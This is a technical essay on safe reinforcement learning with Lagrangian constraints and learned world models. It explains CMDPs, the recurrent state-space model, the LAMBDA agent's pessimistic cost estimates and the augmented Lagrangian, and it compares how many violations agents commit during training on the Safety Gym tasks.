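# Lagrangian safety constraints in reinforcement learning agents with latent world models

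## Constraints, Lagrange multipliers and learned world models

Reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error. An agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which marks dangerous or harmful steps, and requires the agent to keep total cost under a limit while earning reward. The Lagrangian method is a common way to enforce this limit. It penalizes the agent for each unit of cost by an amount called the Lagrange multiplier, which increases when total cost exceeds the limit and decreases when total cost falls below it.

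An agent that learns by trial and error has to do some unsafe things to find out which things are unsafe. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that this problem is worst for standard model-free agents, which learn from experience without learning to predict what their actions will do. If such an agent also keeps no store of old experience, it must keep having accidents to keep learning from them. They considered agents with a memory or a model more promising. A world model is a learned network that predicts the next state, reward and cost from the current state and action, so an agent that has one can repeat its accidents in simulation instead of in the world.

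Since 2022, several groups have built agents that combine a Lagrange multiplier with a world model, often one trained on camera images. Much of the published evidence concerns only the trained agent, so it doesn't show whether these agents commit fewer violations during training than model-free agents with the same kind of multiplier. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare algorithms by the return and cost of the final policy.

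### The constrained decision problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ for each next state, a reward $r_t$, a cost $c_t$, and a limit $d$ that a person chooses. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

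$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d, \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big], \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big].$$

In Ray and colleagues' experiments, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the cost is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is 25. A policy therefore passes if it averages no more than 25 unsafe steps per episode. Constraining only the average is fairly forgiving, so a policy with no unsafe steps in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth still passes.

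Other work, including *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), writes the same problem with discounted sums, where a cost $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ just below 1. Discounting changes the scale of the total. An agent that incurs a cost of 25 over a 1,000-step episode averages 0.025 per step, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ a steady 0.025 per step sums to only 2.5. Comparing a discounted prediction with an undiscounted limit of 25 therefore loosens the constraint tenfold.

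Ray and colleagues give two reasons to use a constraint instead of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward. First, nobody can work out in advance which penalty corresponds to "at most 25 unsafe steps". The agent learns to be unsafe if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large. Second, a penalty that produces a safe policy by the end of training does not guarantee safety during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the research, compares the multiplier to a collision fine for a self-driving car. If the fine is fixed and each trip pays well enough, reckless driving can be profitable. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and the fine rises until the car meets it.

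Somebody still has to write the cost function, and if it leaves out a hazard, an agent can satisfy its constraint and still be unsafe. Ray and colleagues raise this objection and reply that the methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. That seems right, but it doesn't help with the experiments, where the simulator supplies the cost and "safe" covers only the hazards it counts.

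With camera input, the agent no longer has access to the state $s_t$. It receives an observation $o_t$, an image that depends on the state but hides some of it, so it has to act on a summary of its past observations and actions. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, use this partially observed decision process with an added cost and limit for LAMBDA, an early agent with both a multiplier and a latent world model. The agent must build the summary itself, and one that is good enough for the task may not be good enough for safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. For example, a robot that is about to reverse may need to remember that it has turned its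 back on a fragile vase.

### From a constraint to a moving price

The Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with an unconstrained one that has an extra variable, the multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\pi} \, \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J(\pi) - \lambda \,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The two problems have the same solution, by an argument from As and colleagues. Suppose an opponent chooses $\lambda$ after seeing the policy and tries to make the expression as small as possible. If the policy respects the limit, $J_c(\pi) - d$ is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, and the expression equals the plain reward $J(\pi)$. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can make the expression arbitrarily low by raising $\lambda$. So the best policy in the max-min problem is the one that earns the most reward while respecting the limit.

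Nobody solves this exactly with neural networks. In practice the algorithm alternates small steps, uphill for the policy parameters $\theta$ and downhill for the multiplier:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \nabla_\theta \big[ J(\pi_\theta) - \lambda J_c(\pi_\theta) \big], \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0, \; \lambda + \beta \,(J_c(\pi_\theta) - d)\big).$$

The plus sign in the second rule is correct because the derivative of the objective with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_c - d)$, and gradient descent subtracts this derivative.

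A toy case shows the behaviour. Take a robot whose whole policy is one number, its speed $x$, with reward $20x - x^2$, episode cost $5x$ and a limit of 25. Without the constraint the best speed is 10, which earns 100 and costs 50. With it the best speed is 5, which earns 75 and costs exactly 25. The gradient for the speed is $20 - 2x - 5\lambda$. Start at $x = 0$ and $\lambda = 0$ with policy step size $\alpha = 0.5$, and try two step sizes for the multiplier:

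| Round | Speed ($\beta = 0.04$) | Cost | New $\lambda$ | Speed ($\beta = 0.12$) | Cost | New $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 3 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 37.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 31.3 | 1.75 | 6.25 | 31.3 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 28.1 | 1.88 | 4.38 | 21.9 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 5.31 | 26.6 | 1.94 | 5.31 | 26.6 | 2.06 |

Both runs converge toward speed 5 and $\lambda = 2$. With the slow multiplier, the robot breaks the limit in every round, and with the fast one, it swings from one side of the limit to the other. If the multiplier had started at 2, the first policy step would have landed on speed 5 with no violation, but nobody knows that value beforehand. A Lagrangian agent can therefore break its safety limit throughout training even if it converges to a safe policy.

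Real agents behave much like the toy example. Ji and colleagues start the multiplier at 0.001 in their main single-agent baselines, so cost has almost no effect on early policy updates. They report that a higher starting value makes exploration safer but can interfere with the task, and that a high learning rate for the multiplier causes oscillation. Later designs change the update rule. The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty on the violation, and a PID controller adjusts the multiplier based on the accumulated error and the trend in cost as well as the current cost.

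The model-free baselines add the plain multiplier to PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that restrict how far a single update can move the policy. In 2019, Ray and colleagues found that, on average across 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian incurred about a quarter of the cost per training step of unconstrained PPO and earned about a quarter of its return. In 2023, with a cost limit of 25, Ji and colleagues measured a final cost for PPO-Lagrangian of about 38 on one navigation task (PointGoal1) and about 10 on the same task with a different robot (CarGoal1). The final costs for TRPO-Lagrangian were about 23 and 27, respectively. Beating "the Lagrangian baseline" can therefore mean different things depending on the baseline and the task.

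### The recurrent state-space model

An agent could in principle predict future camera images pixel by pixel, but that is expensive and mostly unnecessary. A latent world model compresses the past into a short vector, the latent state, and predicts how that vector changes. LAMBDA and SafeDreamer, a later agent from Peking University, both use a design called the recurrent state-space model (RSSM). It comes from Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, who built it for an agent called PlaNet. With a cost head added, the pieces are:

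$$\begin{aligned}
\text{recurrent state:} \quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{prior:} \quad & \hat z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t) \\
\text{posterior:} \quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \\
\text{prediction heads:} \quad & p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t), \quad p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t), \quad p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}$$

At each step, a recurrent network (one that feeds its own output back in as input) deterministically combines the previous latent state and action into $h_t$. Before the new image arrives, the model uses $h_t$ alone to produce the prior, a probability distribution over the stochastic latent $z_t$. An encoder, usually a convolutional network, then compresses the image, and the model combines the result with $h_t$ to form the posterior, an updated distribution over the same $z_t$. The pair $(h_t, z_t)$ is the latent state, from which three heads predict the image, the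 reward and the cost.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the state is split in two so that the deterministic part carries memory and the stochastic part captures uncertainty. Hafner and colleagues, who designed PlaNet, arrived at the split by considering each part alone. A purely stochastic model has trouble remembering anything for more than a few steps, because every transition passes through a random draw. A purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its mistakes. In their experiments, they found that good planning needed both parts.

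Training uses sequences from a replay buffer, the store of everything the agent has experienced so far. Up to weights on the terms, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \; -\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \mathrm{KL}\big[\, q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t) \,\big].$$

The first three terms reward accurate predictions. The last, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior is from the prior. This term matters because the agent has no images when it imagines the future and must rely on the prior alone. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) splits the term into two parts and weights them separately. One part trains the prior to predict the posterior, and the other keeps the posterior simple enough to predict.

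PlaNet had no cost head because its tasks had no costs. The safe agents train theirs on the cost signal from real steps, so the cost head cannot learn to recognize unsafe steps without examples of them. LAMBDA begins with data from a random policy or an existing data set. Unless unsafe examples have already been collected, the agent has to produce at least a few itself.

### Imagined rollouts and the TD(λ) return

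An imagined rollout starts from a latent state the model inferred from real experience. The policy picks an action, the recurrent network and the prior produce the next latent state, the heads predict its reward and cost, and the loop repeats. The loop needs no images because the policy and the heads work on latent states, so a graphics card can run thousands of rollouts at once. The rollouts are short, partly because each prediction starts from the previous one and errors accumulate. SafeDreamer uses 15 steps when it trains a policy this way.

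Fifteen steps of an episode of 1,000 leave out nearly all the cost. The agent therefore also trains a critic, a network that predicts the discounted sum of costs from a given state onwards, and joins the two sources with the TD($\lambda$) return. (The $\lambda$ in this name is a mixing weight between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the Lagrange multiplier; call it $\kappa$.) Huang and colleagues write the cost version as a recursion that runs backwards from the end of the rollout at step $H$:

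$$C^{\kappa}(s_t) = \begin{cases} c(s_t) + \gamma \big( (1-\kappa)\, V_c(s_{t+1}) + \kappa\, C^{\kappa}(s_{t+1}) \big) & t < H \\ V_c(s_t) & t = H \end{cases}$$

Here $s_t$ is the latent state, $c(s_t)$ is the predicted cost of that step and $V_c$ is the cost critic. For example, in a rollout of three states with $\gamma = 0.9$, the cost model predicts 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and the critic gives 2 for the second state and 4 for the third. With $\kappa = 0$, the return at the first state is 1.8, which comes almost entirely from the critic's estimate for the second state. With $\kappa = 1$, it is 4.14, because the predicted cost in the second state and the critic's estimate for the third both count in full. With $\kappa = 0.5$, it is 2.97. As $\kappa$ increases, the return depends less on the critic and any bias it has, and more on the model's chain of predictions. The same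 calculation applies to the reward, with a separate critic.

These returns can then replace $J$ and $J_c$ in the Lagrangian, so that the agent applies the constraint within the model. The agent can update its multiplier from the cost the model predicts or from the cost incurred in real episodes, and the choice matters a good deal if the model is wrong.

### Three uses of one model

The simplest use of a world model is as a representation. The agent trains the model, uses its latent state as a compact substitute for the camera image, and learns the policy from real steps only. In a comparison of earlier agents, Huang and colleagues put Safe SLAC in this class because it has a latent model and a Lagrange multiplier but plans neither online nor in the background. Any gain in such an agent has to come from better features or from reusing old data, since the policy is never trained on imagined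 accidents.

Background planning trains the policy on imagined rollouts between real steps, and the policy then acts without any search. Most of this work follows Dreamer, the successor to PlaNet, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Dream to Control*. Every link in Dreamer from action to latent state to predicted reward is a neural network, so the agent can compute how a small change in an action would alter the whole return and use that to adjust the policy. PPO, by contrast, has to estimate that effect from the outcomes of sampled actions. On 20 image-based control tasks, Dreamer averaged 823 points after 5 million real steps, against 786 after 100 million for the best model-free agent. These tasks had no safety costs, but a saving of this size is the main reason to expect fewer accidents from such agents, because they have fewer real steps in which accidents can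 happen. LAMBDA extended the approach to constrained tasks three years later.

In online planning, the agent uses the model to choose actions while it acts. At every real step, PlaNet samples many candidate action sequences, runs each through the model, keeps the highest-scoring ones and samples again around those. After several rounds, it executes only the first action of the resulting plan, then replans from the next image. Decisions are therefore slow, and they can also be short-sighted because a planner without a critic ignores anything beyond its horizon. Hafner and colleagues found that Dreamer, which has a critic, was more robust to the choice of horizon. However, online planning lets the agent compare plans and reject a dangerous one before acting, whereas a trained policy can only act on what it has already learned.

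In their survey, Wang and colleagues make the same distinction between planning with a model and learning from imagination. They caution that a policy trained in imagination can keep biases it learned from the model even after it stops consulting the model. They list testing other policies inside a model as a further use. The three uses can occur together, and SafeDreamer has versions that plan online and one that trains its policy in the background.

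### The benchmarks

Nearly all the measurements come from two related sets of simulated tasks. Ray and colleagues released the first, Safety Gym, in 2019 with three robots. Point moves on a flat plane and has one control for turning and one for driving, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs and must first learn to walk. In the Goal task the robot moves to a series of marked places, in Push it pushes a box to them, and in Button it presses whichever button lights up.

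The robot incurs costs from the obstacles between it and its goal. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot should not enter, vases are fragile objects, pillars are fixed, and gremlins move around. In the Button task, pressing a wrong button also incurs a cost. A higher number at the end of a task name means denser obstacles, so PointGoal2 is more crowded than PointGoal1. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of each episode, which keeps an agent from memorising a safe route. Many of the comparisons use SG6, a set of six tasks that includes every robot and every task type at least once.

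Safety-Gymnasium (Ji et al., 2023) rebuilt the suite on a maintained version of the physics simulator, added the four-legged Ant and a Racecar, and introduced more realistic camera tasks. It also retuned the Point and Car robots to stop them from oscillating, so costs measured in the two suites are not strictly comparable.

The form of the input matters as much as the robot. Safety Gym's default is a pseudo-lidar, a ring of readings with a separate set for each kind of object, so the robot effectively receives labelled distances in all directions. Camera agents get much less information. LAMBDA, for example, works from 64-by-64-pixel images from the robot's viewpoint, which don't show what is behind it. An image-based agent that outperforms a lidar-based PPO-Lagrangian does so with the harder input, but the two agents are not solving quite the same problem.

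Huang and colleagues note that the robot starts each episode in a safe spot, so an agent that stays put satisfies any cost limit. A low cost is therefore informative only if the agent also earns a decent reward.

### Three measures of safety

Evaluation cost is the average cost per episode in separate test episodes. LAMBDA and SafeDreamer both use ten episodes of 1,000 steps, with no learning during the test, and As and colleagues state that they discard the test data afterwards. It measures the policy at the time of the test and excludes costs incurred during training.

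Cost rate, which As et al. call cost regret, is the total cost over all training steps divided by the number of steps $N$, $\rho_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} c_t$. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25 per episode, an agent whose average training episode exactly meets the limit has a cost rate of 0.025. Total violations is the same sum without the division. If each step's cost is 0 or 1, it equals the number of unsafe steps the agent took during training.

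Ray and colleagues recommended cost rate rather than total cost, a choice they called "potentially controversial". They wanted an intuitive measure that includes every unsafe step, not just those over the limit, and that allows comparison between runs of different lengths. They conceded that a run whose cost fluctuates widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that averaging over a much longer run can hide a bad start.

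The second weakness bears directly on world models, because the runs usually do differ in length. As and colleagues record LAMBDA's results after 1 or 2 million steps and compare them with model-free agents trained for 10 million, or 100 million for Doggo. Suppose, with invented cost figures, that an agent with a world model trains for 1 million steps and a model-free agent for 10 million, and that the model-free agent has a bad first million and then settles just inside the limit:

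| | World-model agent | Model-free agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1 million | 10 million |
| Evaluation cost at the end | 24 | 24 |
| Cost rate | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Total violations | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| Violations in the first million steps | 50,000 | 80,000 |

The two agents tie on evaluation cost. The world-model agent has a clearly worse cost rate, at twice the permitted 0.025, but it reached a safe policy with a sixth of the unsafe steps. It also had fewer unsafe steps over the first million steps, where both agents had equal experience. If each unsafe step damages something, such as a car or a vase, the total number of unsafe steps measures the damage done in training. The cost rate still matters to someone who has to run the robot for a fixed period regardless of the results, since it gives the expected damage per hour of training. The last row, which gives violations at an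 equal number of steps, is probably the fairest comparison of learning methods, but only if both agents have also learned the task by then, since a model-free agent that has barely begun to move can look very safe.

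## LAMBDA: imagined rollouts with pessimistic costs

A policy that learns inside a world model also learns from the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can squeeze past a vase without touching it, the policy learns to squeeze past vases, and the error is discovered only when the robot hits a real one. LAMBDA (Lagrangian model-based agent), which As and colleagues at ETH Zurich published in January 2022, addresses this problem by using several world models that fit the agent's experience about equally well. The policy has to meet the cost limit in whichever model predicts the highest cost.

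Otherwise LAMBDA resembles Dreamer, and its programmers started from a Dreamer codebase, according to the notes with its public code. It learns a recurrent state-space model and trains its policy by background planning. The cost head gives the probability that a step is unsafe, which suits tasks where the cost is always 0 or 1.

### Five models from one training run

A world model can be uncertain because of chance or hidden information. A gremlin behind the robot could be anywhere, and more training won't change that. The stochastic latent in the RSSM represents this kind of uncertainty. But a model can also be uncertain because it has had too little data. Many settings of the network's weights may fit the agent's experience equally well and still give different predictions for situations the robot has rarely been in. More data would resolve these differences.

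Bayesian statistics expresses this ignorance as a posterior $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$ given the data $\mathcal{D}$. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so LAMBDA approximates it with SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), a method that Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019. As the weights change during training, SWAG tracks their running average and how much they vary around it, and uses these as the mean and covariance of a normal distribution. Each draw from the distribution is a complete world model with slightly different weights. The agent trains only one network, which takes much less computation than training five.

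With $\Theta$ as the set of plausible models, the problem LAMBDA would ideally solve is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \max_{\theta \in \Theta} J(\pi, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\theta' \in \Theta} J_c(\pi, \theta') \le d.$$

The agent is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. In the slides for their conference talk, As and colleagues note that the inner maximisation is intractable, because it would mean searching through every plausible set of weights. LAMBDA samples a few instead:

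1. Take a sequence of real experience from the replay buffer and infer a latent state from it.
2. Draw one set of weights from the SWAG distribution.
3. Let the policy act for 15 steps inside that model, starting from the inferred latent state.
4. Compute the TD($\lambda$) returns for reward and cost, using the critics for everything after step 15.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are five reward estimates and five cost estimates.
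6. Keep the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate.

The two estimates can come from different models. Suppose the five models predict rewards of 12, 15, 11, 14 and 13, and costs of 18, 22, 31, 20 and 24, all converted to the scale of a full episode. LAMBDA uses the highest reward, 15, from the second model, and the highest cost, 31, from the third. If the cost limit is 25, LAMBDA has to make the policy safer, even though the other four models predict costs below the limit. An agent that used the average cost, 23, would treat the policy as meeting the limit.

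As in Dreamer, the agent then improves the policy by backpropagating through the model to find how a small change in the policy would alter each estimate. In the example, the cost gradient passes only through the third model, because small changes in the other four estimates don't change the maximum. The reward gradient passes only through the second model. Each update therefore makes the policy slightly safer under the model that currently predicts the highest cost.

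Optimism about reward encourages exploration. If the five models' reward predictions for a region differ, at least one may be high, so the policy visits the region and collects data that would resolve the disagreement. Pessimism about cost discourages exploration, and when both the reward and the cost of a region are uncertain, the Lagrange multiplier determines which effect is stronger.

The highest of five cost estimates is only moderately pessimistic. If the posterior were exactly right, the real environment would be a sixth draw from the same distribution, as likely as any other to have the highest cost. The real cost would then exceed all five estimates one time in six. If the estimates are normally distributed, the highest is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The SWAG samples all come from a single training run, so they can share errors, which can make the real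 cost exceed all five estimates more often.

Pessimism also does little at the start of training, when the agent would need it most. Until the cost head has unsafe examples to learn from, all five models are likely to predict costs near zero, so the highest estimate will be near zero too. The method starts to help once the agent has had some accidents and the models disagree about where the next one might happen.

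Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), who introduced the competing method Safe SLAC in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, argue that LAMBDA is too cautious because a pessimistic agent leaves part of its cost budget unused and so gives up reward it could have earned within the limit. This is a drawback if the aim is to maximise reward within the limit, but an advantage if the aim is to reduce accidents. LAMBDA's sampling also takes time. On the same hardware, a million steps of PointGoal1 took LAMBDA 13 hours and 20 minutes and Safe SLAC 10 hours and 14 minutes.

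### The augmented Lagrangian

LAMBDA must now trade off one number for reward against one for cost. Let $g = J_c(\pi) - d$ be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. In the exact max-min problem, the minimizing $\lambda$ jumps from 0 to infinity as soon as $g$ rises above zero, and gradient methods cannot handle this jump.

The augmented Lagrangian removes the jump by making it expensive for $\lambda$ to move far from its current value $\lambda_k$:

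$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \Big[ -\lambda g + \frac{1}{2\mu} (\lambda - \lambda_k)^2 \Big].$$

The positive number $\mu$ is the penalty coefficient. A small $\mu$ keeps the multiplier close to where it was, and a large one lets it move freely. (As and colleagues print the last term with $1/\mu$, but the rules they go on to use follow only from $1/(2\mu)$.) Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives $-g + (\lambda - \lambda_k)/\mu = 0$, so the best choice is $\lambda_k + \mu g$, or zero if that is negative. This is the new multiplier:

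$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max(0, \; \lambda_k + \mu g).$$

Substituting this value back into the bracket gives the penalty $\Psi$ that the agent subtracts from the reward:

$$\Psi = \begin{cases} \lambda_k g + \dfrac{\mu}{2} g^2 & \text{if } \lambda_k + \mu g \ge 0 \\[2mm] -\dfrac{\lambda_k^2}{2\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The multiplier rule is the same as in the plain Lagrangian method, with $\mu$ as the step size, but the penalty is different. In the upper case, the penalty's derivative with respect to cost is $\lambda_k + \mu g$, which equals the new multiplier, so the policy responds to a violation immediately. A plain Lagrangian agent first updates the policy with the old multiplier, then raises the multiplier for the next round. In the lower case, the penalty doesn't depend on the cost, so the policy follows the reward alone.

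Suppose the multiplier is 0.5, $\mu$ is 0.1, the limit is 25 and the policy's estimated cost is 30. After one update, the estimated cost falls to 10:

| Round | $\lambda_k$ | Cost | $g$ | $\lambda_k + \mu g$ | Penalty $\Psi$ | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 5 | 1.0 | 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 10 | −15 | −0.5 | −1 / 0.2 = −5 | 0 |

In the first round, one more unit of cost would lower the objective by 1.0, twice as much as under a plain Lagrangian with a multiplier of 0.5. In the second round, the policy is well inside its limit. A plain Lagrangian with a multiplier of 1.0 would still reward the agent for reducing cost further, perhaps by hardly moving, but the augmented version does not. Its multiplier drops to zero, though the quadratic term would penalize the agent as soon as the cost rose above 25 again.

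For the robot whose policy is a single speed, the augmented Lagrangian with $\mu = 0.1$ gives costs of 36.1, 29.9, 27.2 and 26.0 in the first four rounds, if the robot uses the best speed for the penalty in each round. With the plain method and the slower multiplier, the cost started at 50 and was still 28.1 in the fourth round. The augmented version lowers the cost toward the limit faster and doesn't swing below it, but the robot still breaks the limit in all four rounds.

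LAMBDA never lowers $\mu$ during training, so the penalty can only become stricter. Both the penalty and the multiplier are computed from the highest of the five imagined costs, not from the cost of real episodes. If all the models underestimate the cost, the multiplier can fall while the robot keeps hitting vases.

### Final costs and training costs on six tasks

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on the SG6 tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. By the end of training, its evaluation cost was under the limit on all six tasks. LAMBDA used camera images, while the model-free agents used lidar readings. In the slides, As and colleagues say LAMBDA needs 5 to 10 times fewer steps than the model-free agents to learn the tasks.

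LAMBDA's costs during training are less impressive. For each task, As and colleagues divide an agent's cost rate by that of unconstrained PPO, so a score of 1 means the two rates are equal. Averaged over the six tasks, LAMBDA scored 0.466, TRPO-Lagrangian 0.399 and PPO-Lagrangian 0.407. LAMBDA's average was less than half the unconstrained rate, but both model-free Lagrangian agents had slightly lower costs.

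These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how long each agent trained. In LAMBDA's learning curves, dashed lines mark the model-free agents' performance after their full training of 10 million steps or more. If the baselines' cost rates also came from runs of 10 million steps, the baselines would have committed 8 to 15 times as many violations as LAMBDA on the two PointGoal tasks, which would strongly favor world models.

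The rates come from much shorter runs. As et al. state that they recorded all methods' results after 1 or 2 million steps, and the longer training applies only to the dashed lines. They also label the comparison "Same amount of training" in their slides.

Older results fit this reading. Ray and colleagues trained the same baselines on the same six tasks for the full 10 or 100 million steps and got normalised cost rates of 0.322 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.323 for PPO-Lagrangian. The higher values in the LAMBDA comparison are what one would expect from agents that had less time to reduce their costs. The returns on DoggoGoal1 are stronger evidence. The LAMBDA results imply that unconstrained PPO earned only about 1.1 there, which means the Doggo had barely learned to walk, whereas fully trained agents in Ray and colleagues' experiments earned tens of points.

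On the PointGoal tasks, each agent's cost rate therefore covers one million steps, and multiplying the two gives the total number of violations. The figures for the baselines are approximate because they come from normalised scores:

| Unsafe steps in the first million | LAMBDA | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 34,000 | 28,500 | 29,500 |
| PointGoal2 | 43,000 | 57,100 | 65,500 |

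An agent that averaged exactly the limit per episode would have taken 25,000 unsafe steps, so all three agents exceeded the limit over the course of training. With equal experience, LAMBDA committed 15 to 19 percent more violations than the baselines on PointGoal1 and 25 to 34 percent fewer on PointGoal2, which has more obstacles. The average over all six tasks slightly favours the baselines.

This may partly be because LAMBDA learns to move towards its goals sooner and so meets more hazards in its first million steps. The average over six tasks includes DoggoGoal1, where a model-free robot that can hardly walk has few chances to enter a hazard. The averages don't show how much of the difference comes from caution rather than incompetence.

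LAMBDA compares better if each agent stops training once it has learned the task. A model-free agent that needs 5 to 10 million steps and averages 25 unsafe steps per episode would accumulate 125,000 to 250,000 unsafe steps, while LAMBDA accumulated 34,000 on PointGoal1. The baselines' actual totals over the longer runs could be higher or lower, but this rough estimate suggests that LAMBDA could commit fewer violations just by needing less training.

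Later work has sometimes credited LAMBDA with more than this. In *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023) cite the LAMBDA paper for the view that model-free methods in principle lead to more violations, so they focus on agents with world models when they compare violations during training. The average cost rates in the LAMBDA paper don't support this view for equal amounts of training.

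Zhan and colleagues found that a different kind of constraint could improve on LAMBDA. They object that a limit on an episode's total cost is too soft, because it doesn't require any particular state to be safe. Like LAMBDA, their agent learns an RSSM from images, but it has no Lagrange multiplier. It trains an extra network, which they call a barrier-like function, to give positive values to safe latent states and negative values to unsafe ones. A training condition limits how much this value may shrink from one step to the next, so that an agent in a safe state should stay in safe states. The same condition pushes an agent in an unsafe state back towards safety. There is no formal guarantee, because the camera shows only part of the scene.

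Training on the SG6 tasks ran for 1 million steps, or 2 million for Doggo. The barrier agent had a lower cost rate than LAMBDA and Safe SLAC on every task except PointGoal2, and a lower evaluation cost on all six. An agent with a world model can therefore commit fewer violations during training than LAMBDA did, and the form of the constraint seems to account for at least some of the difference. PointGoal2, the exception, is also the task on which LAMBDA beat the model-free baselines.

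### Removing one part at a time

As and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of an agent to see what it contributes. The first removed the penalty, so the policy was trained only to maximize reward. This agent broke the cost limit, so LAMBDA was not safe simply because policies trained in imagination happen to move cautiously.

Another ablation replaced the policy and its critics with an online planner, which did worse than LAMBDA, probably because its horizon was short. If a robot is on course to reach a cluster of hazards in 30 steps, a 15-step rollout ends before it gets there, and without a cost critic the planner has no estimate of the costs that come later. The result counts against planning without critics, but not against online planning in general.

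The ablation most relevant to LAMBDA's central idea still sampled several models, but used their mean reward and mean cost instead of the highest estimates. The original LAMBDA found policies that were safer and better at the task, which is some evidence against the view that pessimism sacrifices reward for no benefit. However, the ablation removed optimism about rewards and pessimism about costs together. Optimism could account for the higher reward and pessimism for the lower cost, or better exploration could have improved the world model and helped with both. Testing an agent with pessimistic costs and average rewards would have helped separate these explanations.

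### The transparent box

LAMBDA stayed within its cost limit on PointPush1 but hardly learned the task. When the robot is close enough to push the box, the box fills most of the camera image and hides the goal and the hazards. Because the agent earned so little reward, its low cost on this task is weak evidence that it is safe.

To test whether the blocked view caused the failure, As and colleagues made the box transparent, kept the rest of the task the same, and trained the agent again. LAMBDA then learned to push the box to the goal while staying within the cost limit, so the earlier failure came from the box blocking the camera's view rather than from the learning method.

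The latent state evidently didn't carry enough information forward to solve this problem. The robot can often see the goal and the hazards before it reaches the box, and the recurrent part of the world model should, in principle, have preserved that information. Hogewind and colleagues found that Safe SLAC failed on PointPush1 in the same way, and they blame the same lack of visibility. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, the model-free agents earned more reward on this task than all three agents with world models.

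The model-free agents had an advantage here unrelated to how they learn. Ray and colleagues explain that for the default lidar in Safety Gym, the simulator goes through the list of objects and fills in a reading for the direction of each one, rather than tracing rays through the scene. A box in front of the robot therefore doesn't block a lidar agent's readings for the goal or the hazards behind it.

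### Safety during learning

Yarden As and colleagues said they had not solved the problem of safe training. They left open how to satisfy the constraints throughout learning, and not just at the end, and suggested building prior knowledge about safety into the world model. If a designer could supply the link between states and costs in advance, the agent might learn to avoid hazards from imagined accidents alone.

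This would remove the need to have accidents just to train the cost head, but the agent would still need a model that correctly predicts where its actions lead, including near hazards it has never approached. With camera images, it would also have to recognise a hazard from its appearance before ever experiencing one.

*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), by two of LAMBDA's authors and a third colleague, criticises model-free methods that converge to a safe policy only eventually and are mostly unsafe while they learn. The proposed agent, CERL, keeps LAMBDA's pessimism where the model is uncertain, as does the later ActSafe. But CERL brings the constraint into the policy update through a log barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit from below. This strongly discourages the optimiser from reaching the limit,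 whereas a Lagrange multiplier usually rises only after the estimated cost has exceeded it. The barrier requires the agent to start from a policy that already satisfies the constraint, which is hard for a robot with no knowledge of its surroundings.

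## Safe SLAC and MBPPO-Lagrangian: separating the latent state from imagination

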